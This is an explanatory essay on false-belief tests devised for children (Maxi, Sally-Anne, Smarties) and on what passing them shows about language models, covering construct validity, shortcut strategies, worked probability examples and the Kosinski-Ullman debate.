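# False-belief tests made for children, and what they show about language models

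## How false-belief tests work and how children are scored

A false-belief test is a short story, told or acted out with dolls, that ends in a question about what one of the characters will do or think. The character has missed an event and so believes something that is no longer true, and the correct answer is the one that matches this belief. Developmental psychologists devised these tests for young children in the early 1980s, to fix a problem with an earlier experiment on a chimpanzee, and hundreds of articles have used them since. In the past few years researchers have given the same stories to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the stronger models now routinely answer the classic versions correctly. How much those answers show about the models depends on what the tests were originally meant to measure.

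### The argument of 1978

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the phrase *theory of mind* in an article that asked whether the chimpanzee has one. The phrase means the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to use them to predict behaviour. They called it a theory because an observer cannot see mental states and has to infer them.

Premack and Woodruff tested an adult chimpanzee called Sarah. She watched short films of a man facing a problem, such as bananas out of his reach or being locked in a cage, and then chose among photographs, one of which showed the solution (a stick, a key). Sarah consistently chose the solution. They took this as a sign that she recognised what the man wanted and was trying to do.

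According to teaching material from The Open University, several philosophers independently objected that Sarah might have been solving the problem herself. A chimpanzee who knows that keys open cages will pick the key whether or not she thinks about the man inside. Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman, who all wrote commentaries on the article, looked for a situation where this shortcut would give the wrong answer, and they arrived at one involving a false belief.

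Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, restate the reasoning with an example. A knows there is chocolate in a basket and sees B, who is looking for food. A expects B to go to the basket. A may have worked this out from what B believes, or may just as easily have ignored B's mind and reasoned that a hungry person will go where the chocolate is. As long as B's belief is true, both methods give the same prediction, so an experimenter can't tell which one A is using, however many predictions are correct.

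Now let somebody move the chocolate to a box while B is out of the room. If A goes by the facts, A will predict the box. If A goes by B's belief, A will predict the basket. In terms of probability, a correct answer about a true belief is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it leaves the odds between them where they were. A correct answer about a false belief is very likely if A tracks beliefs and very unlikely if A reports the facts, so it shifts the odds a great deal. (It does so only between those two hypotheses. Some third way of reaching the right answer would go undetected.)

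Harman's commentary described a test close to the later one. One chimpanzee watches a second chimpanzee see a banana go into a pot. Somebody then moves the banana to another pot while the second chimpanzee is distracted. The question is where the first chimpanzee expects the second to reach. Dennett's example came from the puppet theatre. Small children squeal with delight when Punch gets ready to throw a box over a cliff, because they saw Judy climb out of it and know that Punch did not see her.

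Primatologists answered the original question "no" and set it aside for some years, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, but researchers who studied children began studying it.

### Maxi, Sally and the Smarties tube

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, at the University of Salzburg, turned the philosophers' suggestion into an experiment. As the psychology site PsyBlog retells it, a boy called Maxi watches his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard. While he is out playing, she uses some of it for a cake and puts the rest in a green cupboard. When Maxi comes back wanting his chocolate, the experimenter asks the child being tested where Maxi will look for it. The right answer is the blue cupboard, even though the chocolate is no longer there. This is the original *unexpected-transfer task*, a false-belief task in which an object moves while the character is away.

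Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about beliefs*, gave children two stories of this kind and counted those who pointed to the right place in both. None of the children between three and four did, compared with 57% of those between four and six and 86% of those between six and nine. The common summary that children pass "at four" therefore slightly overstates how well they did in this first experiment, since 43% of the middle group failed.

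Wimmer and Perner then continued the stories, with Maxi wanting either to mislead a rival about where the chocolate was or to inform a friend. A child who understands Maxi's mistake should expect him to send the friend to the cupboard where he believes the chocolate is, and the rival to the other one. Children who had answered the first question correctly also got this second inference right 85% of the time, whatever their age. Another group heard a separate story in which a character said something untrue to get their way. Children aged four to five recognised the lie 28% of the time, and children aged five to six did so 94% of the time.

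Two years later Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) simplified the story to use with autistic children, and their version has become the standard. The experimenter introduces two dolls, Sally and Anne, and checks that the child can tell which is which. Sally puts a marble into her basket and leaves. Anne takes the marble out and hides it in her box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks, "Where will Sally look for her marble?"

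The study tested 61 children. Of the 27 with no diagnosis, who averaged about four and a half years old, 23 (85%) pointed to the basket, as did 12 of the 14 children with Down syndrome (86%). Only 4 of the 20 autistic children (20%) did, although the autistic group averaged nearly twelve years old and had higher mental ages than the children with Down syndrome. The researchers had included the children with Down syndrome to see whether a general learning delay was enough to make children fail, and found that it was not.

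Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987), in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, used a container whose contents do not match its label, in what is now called the *unexpected-contents task*. The container is a tube of Smarties, coloured chocolate sweets that come in a distinctive cardboard tube. Barreau and Morton (1999), in *Pulling smarties out of a bag*, describe the procedure. The experimenter shows a three-year-old the closed tube and asks what is in it, and the child says Smarties. The experimenter opens the tube to show that it holds something else, typically a pencil, then puts the pencil back and closes the tube. The experimenter then asks what a friend who has not looked inside will think is in the tube, and what the child thought was in it before it was opened. The right answer to both questions is Smarties. Many three-year-olds answer "a pencil", even about their own earlier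 belief, a minute or so after saying "Smarties" aloud.

The Smarties task was designed to test other explanations for three-year-olds' failures, which Wimmer and Perner had attributed to a missing concept. The children might have forgotten essential facts of the story, not known what people normally expect in such a situation, or misunderstood the question. The Smarties task makes the second explanation unlikely, because the child has just voiced the normal expectation about what is in the tube. The 1987 paper argued for "a conceptual deficit", in the words of its subtitle.

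### Control questions and the real-location error

False-belief tasks require several things of a child besides knowing that people can be mistaken. Bloom and German point out that a child hearing the Sally-Anne story must follow two characters, notice that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both the old and the new location, and understand that the experimenter is asking where Sally *will* look, not where she *should* look. Experimenters therefore ask control questions alongside the false-belief question. The memory question is some form of "Where did Sally put the marble in the beginning?" and the reality question is "Where is the marble now?"

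If a child gets the control questions wrong, the answer about Sally is hard to interpret, and researchers commonly leave that child out of the results. If the child gets them right but still says Sally will look in the box, forgetting is unlikely to explain the mistake. In the 1985 study, every child answered both control questions correctly, including the 16 autistic children who failed the question about Sally. In the 1983 study, when children between four and six gave a wrong answer, they had forgotten the original location in only about a fifth of cases.

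It is also worth recording which wrong answer a child gives. Three-year-olds say that Maxi will look where the chocolate really is, usually with confidence, rather than spreading their answers evenly over the two locations. *What do four-year-olds have in common with Frege* (Counihan, 2002) describes a small pilot study in which Counihan and a colleague found the same pattern among eleven Dutch preschoolers with a mean age of about three and a half. The teacher left the room, and the experimenter and the child hid in a play tent. When asked whether the teacher had seen them hide, all but one of the children said no, some with evident delight. When asked where the teacher thought they were, nearly all said "here" or "in the tent", and most kept to that answer when the experimenter suggested the spot by the television instead.

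This error is the answer that Dennett and the others had predicted for somebody who consults the facts and ignores the other mind, so it suggests that young children do use the shortcut the test was meant to expose. It also makes mere confusion unlikely. With two locations to choose from, a confused child who guesses will be right half the time, so a group of children who score 15 or 20% are consistently following a rule that is wrong for this question. When the same children score 80% a year or two later, they have switched from one systematic answer to the opposite one, which is a more interesting change than gradually becoming less confused. Psychologists still disagree about the cause, and Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) describe a camp that blames the memory and self-control the task requires.

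### What 178 studies found together

By the late 1990s, there were many false-belief studies, and their results conflicted. Some researchers reported three-year-olds who passed, others reported four-year-olds who failed, and a few doubted that there was any real age trend. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies with 591 conditions, each consisting of one group of children given one version of the task. To keep the data cleaner, they limited their main analysis to 362 conditions in which children judged somebody else's belief, more than 80% of the children passed the control questions, and the researchers had dropped few participants.

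Age had a strong effect. At 30 months, the youngest age in the data, more than 80% of answers were wrong. At 44 months half were right. Up to about 41 months children scored reliably below chance, and from 48 months reliably above it, so the switch from the systematic error to the systematic correct answer takes place within roughly half a year on either side of age three and a half to four. Wellman and colleagues fitted the trend with a simple equation, in which *p* is the proportion of correct answers:

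ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −3.96 + 0.09 × age in months

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. At 44 months the right-hand side is zero, which means even odds. Each further year multiplies the odds by 2.94, so at 56 months the equation gives just under 75% correct.

Much of what experimenters varied made no detectable difference. Children found unexpected-transfer and unexpected-contents tasks about equally hard. They did about as well whether the character was a doll, a drawing, a person on video or a person in the room, and whether the question was where Maxi would look, what he would think or what he would say. Wellman and colleagues give these null results some weight, because children who relied on superficial features of the material should have answered differently when those features changed.

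Children did better if somebody moved the object to trick the character, if the children moved it themselves, if the object was gone by the time the question came (Maxi's mother had used up the chocolate), or if the experimenter stated or pictured the character's belief. Each of these changes roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, enough to raise a group from 50% correct to about two thirds. But they helped older children as much as younger ones. Even when Wellman and colleagues combined the most helpful versions in one statistical model, it predicted above-chance scores only from 40 months. Scores also differed by country. At the age when half of American children answered correctly, an estimated 69% of Australian children and 40% of Japanese children did, though scores rose with age at the same rate in all three countries. The rate was also similar among Baka children, from a hunter-gatherer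 society in Africa, and Quechua-speaking children in Peru.

Wellman and colleagues found no significant difference between questions about another person's false belief and questions about the child's own earlier one. Sobel (2023), in *Growing out of your own mind*, did find a small difference after examining 91 papers and datasets on the unexpected-contents task, and then data on more than 1,200 children from a single laboratory. Three-year-olds were somewhat better at reporting their own past mistake than at predicting somebody else's, and older children showed the reverse. The improvement with age is as clear in the new data as in the old.

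### Construct validity

Whether false-belief tests measure theory of mind is a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The term became established through a 1955 article by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, which dealt with qualities such as anxiety or intelligence, for which there is no independent gauge. Researchers cannot check the Sally-Anne test against a trusted measure of theory of mind, the way they could check a new thermometer against an old one.

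Cronbach and Meehl proposed treating the ability as part of a small theory and testing the theory's predictions. If false-belief tasks measure an understanding of belief, then two tasks that share little except a mistaken character should be about equally hard for children of a given age. Dolls and real people should give the same results. A group with known social difficulties should do worse than a group with a general learning delay, and children who pass should also be able to reason about lies and deception. The findings above support most of these predictions, but no single finding settles whether the tasks measure an understanding of belief. When a prediction fails, it is unclear whether the fault lies with the test, the theory or the experiment.

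Cronbach and Meehl also insisted that what gets validated is a way of drawing conclusions from a test's scores, not the test itself. The evidence collected since 1983 supports a conclusion about preschool children, partly because of facts about them that nobody had much reason to write down.

### How a language model takes the test

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. Developers start with a network whose billions of adjustable numbers are set at random, and run it over an enormous quantity of text from web pages, books and other documents. At every position, the network assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable. After training on trillions of tokens,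 the network continues text very well. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant. They show it examples of good replies. They also have people, other models or automatic checks score its replies, and adjust the numbers to favour replies that score well. Many recent models also write out a long stretch of working before they answer.

One way to give such a model the Sally-Anne test is to compare the probabilities of two completions. The researcher supplies the story and an unfinished sentence, "Sally will look for her marble in the", and compares the probabilities of "basket" and "box" as the next word. If a completion has several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the story and the tokens before it. The model passes the item if "basket" is more probable. Chance is 50%, as it is for a child choosing between two locations, but the result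 is also graded, since 0.60 against 0.15 is a clearer preference than 0.31 against 0.30. A word may get a high probability because it is common or because the story mentioned it last, and longer completions tend to be less probable than shorter ones. Careful researchers therefore swap the containers so that each is the right answer equally often. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which companies do not always provide for their commercial models.

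Alternatively, the researcher asks "Where will Sally look for her marble?" and lets the model write an answer, which a person or another program then marks. This method works with any chatbot, and the researcher can add control questions, use matched stories known as true-belief controls, and ask the model to explain its answer. But the score then depends on the wording of the request, the marking rules and chance, because chatbots usually draw each token at random according to its probability. Suppose a model gives "basket" a probability of 55% and "box" 45%. It passes this item every time if the researcher compares the probabilities. If the researcher instead asks for a one-word answer 100 times, and each answer is drawn according to those probabilities, the model will wrongly answer "box" about 45 times.

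## From a correct answer to a claim about understanding

Suppose a four-year-old and a language model are given the Sally-Anne story, and both answer that Sally will look in the basket. Most psychologists would say that the child attributes a false belief to Sally. The answer alone does not establish this. She might have said "basket" because an older brother told her the answer, or because she has noticed that adults who tell such stories always want to hear where the object was at first. Researchers dismiss these possibilities because of what they know, or assume, about small children.

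Millière and Buckner (2024) write in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a test's validity depends on background assumptions about the people who take it, so a good score on a test validated for humans may not be adequate evidence that a model has the same capacity.

### What the inference takes for granted

False-belief testing relies mainly on four background assumptions. One is that the child has not seen the materials before. If she has never heard of Sally and Anne, she can't be repeating a remembered answer. Another is that she has had no practice on this kind of test. Someone who had worked through thousands of stories about objects that move while their owner is away could learn to name the original place every time, even with new characters and objects, without considering what anybody believes.

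Researchers also assume that the child has limited experience of language. A preschooler has come across few descriptions of people being mistaken, compared with an adult who reads, so she is unlikely to find the answer just by knowing how such descriptions usually continue. Finally, researchers assume that she solves the task in much the same way as other people do, which lets them apply to her what they have learned about people in general. This is the broadest of the four assumptions because it also rules out shortcuts that nobody has thought of yet.

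None of this is safe to assume about a language model. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* (Mitchell, 2025) lists "anthropomorphic assumptions" among the reasons AI test scores mislead. A test that works reasonably well for people may still rest on assumptions that are false for a system with very different abilities to memorise text. Even if the exact question was not in its training data, such a system can piece together an answer from similar questions and answers that were.

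### A worked example with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these assumptions. In a group of 200 children, 100 can attribute false beliefs and 100 cannot, so before the test, the probability that a given child has the ability is 0.5. A child with the ability passes 90% of the time, allowing for lapses of attention. A child without it passes 10% of the time, since young children who fail tend to name the object's real location.

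Ninety of the first hundred pass, and so do ten of the second hundred. That makes 100 passes, 90 of them by children with the ability, so a pass raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9:

P(ability | pass) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Now take 200 models, again split equally between those with the ability and those without it. The models with the ability also pass 90% of the time, but suppose the others pass 80% of the time because they were trained on so many stories of this kind. That gives 90 + 80 = 170 passes, of which 90 come from models with the ability. A pass therefore raises the probability that a model has the ability only from 0.5 to 90/170, or about 0.53, even though the model gave the same answer as the child.

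The strength of the evidence depends on the pass rate among those who understand false beliefs divided by the pass rate among those who don't. For the children this ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so a pass multiplies the odds that a child understands by nine. For the models it is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. The four background assumptions all help keep the second pass rate low. Nobody knows that rate for any actual model, and it could be much less than 80%, but reporting only that a model passed does not show that the rate is low.

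A failure changes the probability that a model has the ability much more than a pass does. In the same example, 10 of the models with the ability fail and 20 of those without it fail, so a failure lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.33. This gives some support to the view that one failure can outweigh many passes, which Ullman (2023) defends with an analogy in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. Suppose a machine answers a hundred problems such as 3 × 7 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be silly to credit it with over 99% success at multiplication, since the one failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers. The argument assumes that a machine with the ability would seldom fail, and that is sometimes doubtful too.

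### Forty items on one template

An obvious remedy is to ask more questions. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote forty new tasks. Forty passes would be much stronger evidence than one if the passes were independent. Each pass would multiply the odds by 1.125, so forty would multiply them by about 111, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99.

But many false-belief stories share a template, a fixed order of events in which only the names and objects change. An object is in one place, its owner leaves, somebody moves it, and the owner returns. Suppose the 80% in the example means that a model without the ability has an 80% chance of having learned the shortcut "name the first place". Such a model passes all forty items if it has learned the shortcut and fails them all if it hasn't, so its chance of passing forty is the same as its chance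 of passing one. If a model with the ability has a 90% chance of getting the whole set right, the probability that a model has the ability is still 0.53 after forty passes. Even if the ability guaranteed a perfect score, the probability would be 1 / 1.8, or about 0.56, and another thousand stories on the same template would not raise it.

Real items usually fall between complete independence and complete dependence. A standard formula gives the effective number of observations as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of answers and *r* is the correlation between them. With forty answers and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is just under two. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) uses the term pseudoreplication for mistakenly treating dependent answers as independent, and recommends averaging answers that belong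 together or using a statistical model that allows for the clustering.

Kosinski's tasks were better protected than this simplified case because each came with control stories that required a different answer. Kosinski also reports that scores on the unexpected-contents and unexpected-transfer tasks correlated at 0.98 across eleven models, and suggests that a single factor, such as an ability to detect false beliefs, drives both. That may be right, but a general improvement in handling written stories would produce the same correlation, as would a shortcut that works on both kinds of task.

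New items help most where a shortcut would give the wrong answer. If models with the ability pass such an item 90% of the time and models without it only 10%, one pass multiplies the odds that a model has the ability by nine. Matching that would take almost nineteen independent passes on the weaker items. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ask for tasks with "radically different patterns" in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter responding to Kosinski. They add that new names and objects in an old pattern are not enough.

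### What a child's failure shows

The inference from a correct answer to understanding is disputed for children as well as for machines. Bloom and German, cited above for their account of the philosophers' argument, wrote their article to persuade psychologists to stop using the false-belief task as a test of theory of mind.

Bloom and German argue, in part, that the false-belief task is hard for reasons unrelated to beliefs. In the "false photograph" task, somebody photographs a scene and then changes it, and the child has to say what is in the picture. Three-year-olds fail this task even though a photograph has no beliefs. They also fail a task that involves no representation at all. The experimenter puts a marble in a box, then hides the box and a basket beside it behind a screen. In front of the screen, the experimenter puts another marble in an identical box and moves it to a second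 basket. Three-year-olds answer incorrectly when asked where the marble behind the screen is. They seem to have trouble setting aside what is in front of them, whatever the subject. Older autistic children pass both of these tasks but fail the false-belief task, so their difficulty appears to be specific to beliefs.

Bloom and German also argue that children can have a theory of mind without passing the false-belief task. In a 1996 experiment by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds watched somebody put an attractive toy on a high shelf while a parent was either present or absent. When they later asked the parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and point to it if the parent had not seen where it went. Children under two already follow other people's gaze, attribute goals and understand pretence. Bloom and German add that three-year-olds and older autistic children both fail the false-belief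 task, though their social lives have almost nothing in common.

These are objections to reading much into a *failure*. Bloom and German say that success is still informative, and that a two-year-old or a chimpanzee who passed would be "big news". To use invented numbers, if two-year-olds who understand false beliefs pass only 20% of the time, and those who don't pass 5% of the time, a pass raises the probability that a child understands them from 0.5 to 0.8, while a failure lowers it only to 0.46. So their article mostly doesn't challenge the inference from passing to understanding, at least for children and animals.

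### A rule about who saw what

William Fabricius, a psychologist at Arizona State University, disputes that step. He and his colleagues propose that many four- and five-year-olds pass by using a rule about who saw what, which involves no idea of belief. They call it perceptual access reasoning. *True Belief Belies False Belief* (Hedger and Fabricius, 2011) breaks the rule into two parts: someone who doesn't see a thing doesn't know about it, and someone who doesn't know gets it wrong. A child using this rule reasons that when Maxi returns, he can't see the chocolate in the green cupboard, so he doesn't know it is there and will go to the wrong place. With two cupboards, the only wrong place is the one where Maxi believes the chocolate is.

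The rule makes its own predictions, so experimenters can test it. If they add a third cupboard that plays no part in the story, a child who uses the rule has two wrong places to choose from and no reason to prefer the one Maxi has in mind. She should fail a true-belief story outright. In such a story, Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate and then goes out to play, and nothing is moved while he is away. He knows where the chocolate is. But he can't see it when he comes back, so by the rule he doesn't know and will go to the empty cupboard.

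| How the child answers | False belief, two options | False belief, with an irrelevant third option | True belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the facts | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Uses the who-saw-what rule | Right | No reason to prefer the right answer | Wrong |
| Attributes a belief | Right | Right | Right |

Fabricius and colleagues found both effects. Among more than 150 five- and six-year-olds, many passed the standard tasks and then chose the irrelevant option when there was one. In a later set of three studies, 108 children took true-belief tasks. Three-year-olds did well, four- and five-year-olds did worse, and six-year-olds did well again. We would expect this U-shaped curve if children first report the facts, then use the rule, and finally attribute beliefs. In one of these studies, 58% of children aged about five and a half passed both a false-belief and a true-belief task, while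 25% passed only the false-belief task.

Hedger and Fabricius conclude that about 35% of children who have just turned five understand belief, although about 75% pass the standard test. If every child who understands belief passes, fewer than half of the children who pass (35 out of 75) understand it, and children who don't understand it pass about 62% of the time (40 out of 65). On those figures, a five-year-old's pass would be more like the model's pass in the invented example than the child's pass in that example.

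Other psychologists have disputed almost every part of this. Josef Perner, who helped devise the original false-belief task, used a simpler version with three options, and he and a colleague concluded that the results refuted the proposal. Hedger and Fabricius reply that Perner's study had unexplained findings and that an attempt to replicate it failed. The review *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* reports that the disagreement may have arisen because Fabricius's version used three yes-no questions, which may have confused the children. An open question would have been easier.

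The main reply to the true-belief results comes from Hannes Rakoczy's group at the University of Göttingen, which accepts that older children fail these tasks but attributes the failures to the oddness of the question. *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks* (Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues, 2022) explains that people don't normally discuss someone's point of view unless that person might be mistaken. When Maxi has seen everything and an adult still asks where he will look, a child who understands false beliefs may suspect a trick. A three-year-old who reports the facts doesn't suspect one and answers correctly. *How do children overcome their pragmatic performance problems* (Schidelko, Proft and Rakoczy, 2022) puts the recovery at around age ten, considerably later than Fabricius does, and suggests that it comes with a growing awareness of how people use questions.

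This explanation makes two predictions. Children should do better when the true-belief question comes before any false-belief question has made them wary, and *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* reports that they do. They should also have no trouble when nobody asks them anything in words. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, a reply to a 2026 article by Fabricius, cites experiments with this result. The result is hard for the who-saw-what account to explain, since its rule should mislead children with or without a spoken question. The same reply acknowledges that in other experiments children had difficulty just where Fabricius predicted, when the character left the scene and the experimenter did not draw attention to it. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, designed an experiment to test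 the competing predictions against each other, but the two sides still disagree about what it shows.

The nonverbal results make it hard to believe that most five-year-olds who pass have no concept of belief, but they don't rule out that some children sometimes use the rule. After four decades, researchers still disagree about how often children without the ability pass. They have made progress on this question only when someone identified a specific shortcut and built a task on which it would fail.

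### Kosinski's dilemma and Ullman's reply

When language models began to pass false-belief tasks, Kosinski concluded that either they have something like theory of mind or they pass by exploiting patterns in language that nobody has noticed. If a machine can solve the tasks without theory of mind, Kosinski asks, "how can we be sure that humans cannot do so, too?" Psychologists would then have to re-examine their tests and decades of findings from research on children.

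Kosinski defends the first possibility against a well-known objection. The philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker in a room who follows written instructions for answering messages in Chinese. To people outside, the person seems to understand Chinese, but understands none of it. Searle concluded that a computer, which also follows instructions, understands nothing either. Kosinski replies that a single neuron doesn't understand anything either. He argues that if every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain were replaced with a tiny room whose operator reproduced exactly what the neuron did, the brain should still count as understanding Chinese, although none of the operators would understand it. He concludes that theory of mind must appear somewhere between one such room and a complete brain, and leaves readers to decide whether current models have reached that point.

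The argument works against the idea that nothing built from rule-following parts could have theory of mind. It does much less to show that a model that passes the tests has theory of mind. Kosinski even says it would be preposterous to credit mental capacities to a single room that could handle theory-of-mind tasks. So what happens inside a system matters as well as its answers, and Ullman's reply rests on this premise.

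Ullman rejects the dilemma. One can accept false-belief tests as valid for people and still doubt a machine that passes them, because people judge other minds by what probably produced the answers as well as by the answers themselves. It is rude to ignore a person who wishes you a nice day, but not a recording triggered by a sensor. Children learn from orders of magnitude less language than a model does, and there is reason to think that their minds are structured differently.

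The worked example shows that this position is consistent. The pass rate can be 10% among children who lack the ability and 80% among models that lack it. The test is then informative about children and nearly useless for models, so psychologists can keep using it with children. The dilemma seems inescapable only if validity belongs to the test itself, whereas Cronbach and Meehl held that it belongs to the conclusions people draw from the scores. Lin similarly argues that anyone who compares scores directly, as Kosinski does in matching GPT-4 with six-year-olds, must first establish *measurement invariance*, which means roughly that a given score reflects the same level of ability in both groups.

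Kosinski's question about humans still deserves an answer. If a shortcut exists, researchers have reason to check whether children use it, and Fabricius's work gives reason to take that possibility seriously. But a system trained on trillions of words can use some shortcuts that a preschooler can't. There is also evidence about people beyond their scores on these tests. Millière and Buckner mention that theory of mind emerges early, applies specifically to agents and can vary independently of general intelligence. The autistic children who passed the photograph task but failed the false-belief task are an example of that independence. Millière and Buckner suggest that claims about models might need comparable supporting evidence.

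Ullman's reply also has a weakness. The differences between a model's training and structure and a child's make a shortcut more likely, but they don't show that the model uses one. Kosinski points out that children too seem to develop theory of mind partly through stories about people with differing beliefs, so a model could have learned from such stories and still have the ability. It could also have the ability despite being built differently from a child. Kosinski notes that insects, birds and mammals evolved wings independently and all use them to fly.

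### Matching behaviour and matching computation

In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) think that much of the disagreement comes from two different meanings of "having" theory of mind. They illustrate this with the mirror test, in which a child or animal with a red mark on its forehead sees itself in a mirror. If it reaches for its own forehead, researchers conclude that it recognises its reflection. They imagine an engineer who has heard of the test and builds a robot with a single instruction, to raise an arm to its forehead if a red dot is in view. The robot passes, and the engineer announces that either the robot recognises itself or the mirror test doesn't test self-recognition in people.

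Neither conclusion follows, and the engineer's reasoning has the same form as Kosinski's dilemma. The robot is enough of a counterexample to show that a system *can* pass without the ability, but not how often this happens. It is less useful as a picture of a language model. We know how the robot works because the engineer wrote the instruction, and a blue dot would expose it at once. No engineer wrote a rule for false-belief stories into GPT-4, and the model handles a good deal of variation.

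Hu and colleagues describe theory of mind as a mapping from what somebody does to what that person believes or wants. One claim about a language model is that its behaviour matches a human's, giving the same output for the same input. A stricter claim is that it gets from input to output by the same kind of computation. The strictest is that this computation works like a theory, in which the reasoner has a model of how beliefs and desires cause actions and runs it backwards to infer the beliefs. Each claim includes the one before it, so evidence for matching behaviour does not establish the other two. Hu and colleagues observe that most studies that credit models with theory of mind rely on matching behaviour, while most of the sceptical ones look for signs that the computation differs. Both sets of findings could therefore be correct.

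Hu and colleagues would rather test for computation. Their reason is practical as well as philosophical, since nobody can list every situation in which people reason about minds, just as nobody can list every possible multiplication. A lookup table gives the right product only for the pairs of numbers it contains. Behaviour on a test is a guide to behaviour elsewhere only if the method that produced it also works elsewhere. This matters even to somebody who accepts Kosinski's view, taken from Alan Turing, that there is little practical difference between having theory of mind and behaving as if one had it.

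Matching human computation is a demanding standard, however, and psychologists don't agree on what that computation is. Besides the theory-like account, Hu and colleagues mention proposals that people simulate others by using their own decision-making, or read mental states more or less directly from visible features. People also use lookup tables at times, such as memorized times tables. It seems too strict to say that a system lacks theory of mind merely because it computes differently. A more reasonable requirement is that it tracks what the character believes, in some form, and uses this to reach its answer, so that the answer changes with the belief but not with irrelevant details. Researchers can look for this in models' behaviour and, increasingly, inside the models.

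### When the reply becomes special pleading

Special pleading means exempting a case, without an independent reason, from a standard that one applies elsewhere. A sceptic who answers every new success with "but it's a machine" is doing this. In terms of the worked example, such a sceptic assumes that models without the ability would pass any test as often as models with it. The ratio of the two pass rates is then always 1, so no result could change the sceptic's mind.

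Ullman comes close to this position, writing that even if future models pass the classic tests and various alterations of them, one can in principle still hold that they lack theory of mind. Ullman also advises starting with a strong presumption against the ability, because people readily see minds where there are none. A low prior is legitimate as long as evidence can change it. From a prior of 0.1, a pass that multiplies the odds by nine raises the probability to 0.5, and a second independent pass of the same quality raises it to 0.9. It would be illegitimate to lower the value of each pass after seeing the result.

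Mitchell's examples show that good scepticism involves identifying a possible shortcut and testing whether the performance survives without it. In 1904 an official investigation in Germany concluded that a horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst suspected another explanation and tested it. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, and also when he could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

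Asking for controls in tests of language models applies the standard that psychologists already use with babies. Mitchell recounts a 2007 experiment in which infants preferred a puppet that had pushed a climber up a hill to one that had pushed it down, apparently because they liked helpfulness. Another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When it bounced in both scenes, the infants showed no preference. The original study's first author criticised this result, and in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

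The same standard applies to failures. Psychologists often attribute a child's wrong answer to memory, attention or an odd question, as Rakoczy's group does with true-belief tasks. Millière and Buckner note that the distinction between competence and performance "cuts both ways": a model may pass without the ability, or have the ability and fail for an unrelated reason. Kosinski gives the example of underprivileged children who got an intelligence-test item wrong because they had never heard of a regatta. Similarly, a model that fails a task involving a transparent container might have trouble with transparency rather than beliefs. Millière and Buckner also warn that such explanations need independent support. Anyone who attributes a model's failure to transparency should check whether it can correctly answer questions about what a person sees through glass when no false belief is involved.

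Pang and colleagues, who are sceptical, meet this standard. They suspect that developers trained or engineered newer models to solve theory-of-mind tasks, and they predict that such models will tend to find false beliefs in stories that merely resemble the familiar ones. They say models could have genuine theory of mind, but they want simpler explanations ruled out before anybody concludes that models have it.

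Sceptics of language models look more evasive than sceptics of children because developers may train the next version of a model on any published story that the current one gets wrong. Hu and colleagues compare this to adding an entry to a lookup table after each mistake, which improves the score without changing the method. Ullman declined to publish a systematic generator of altered stories for this reason, which leaves people who believe in the models' abilities without an agreed test for the models to pass. Hu and colleagues propose testing openly available models, which stay fixed while researchers write new items. If such a model passed varied items written after its release, a sceptic could no longer blame training on those items, and would have to name another shortcut and show that it could produce the answers.

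## The assumption that the materials are unfamiliar

A child hearing the Sally-Anne story for the first time can't have learned the answer beforehand. The right answer is "basket" only because of how the story goes, and if Sally had first put her marble in the box, it would be "box". So a child who says "basket" has either guessed or worked it out from the story, whether by good reasoning or bad.

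Psychologists have little need to check whether a preschooler already knows the test. The stories and their answers appear mostly in journals and textbooks, which three-year-olds can't read. The results also suggest that nobody is coaching the children. Two- and three-year-olds get the question wrong far more often than they would by guessing, and coaching could explain older children's success only if parents in many countries began it at about the same age. Psychologists have therefore been able to use the same few stories for forty years.

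### Children have met mistaken people before

The test is new to the child, but games and stories involving false beliefs probably aren't. She has probably played hide-and-seek, and she may have squealed at a Punch and Judy show, like the children in Dennett's example. Sanefuji and Haryu (2018), in *Preschoolers' Development of Theory of Mind*, point out that *Little Red Riding Hood* depends on false beliefs. The grandmother opens the door because she thinks her granddaughter is outside, and the girl walks in because she thinks her grandmother is in the house. A child can follow the order of events by tracking what each character thinks. To feel the suspense, they argue, the child must also compare what the girl thinks with what the child knows.

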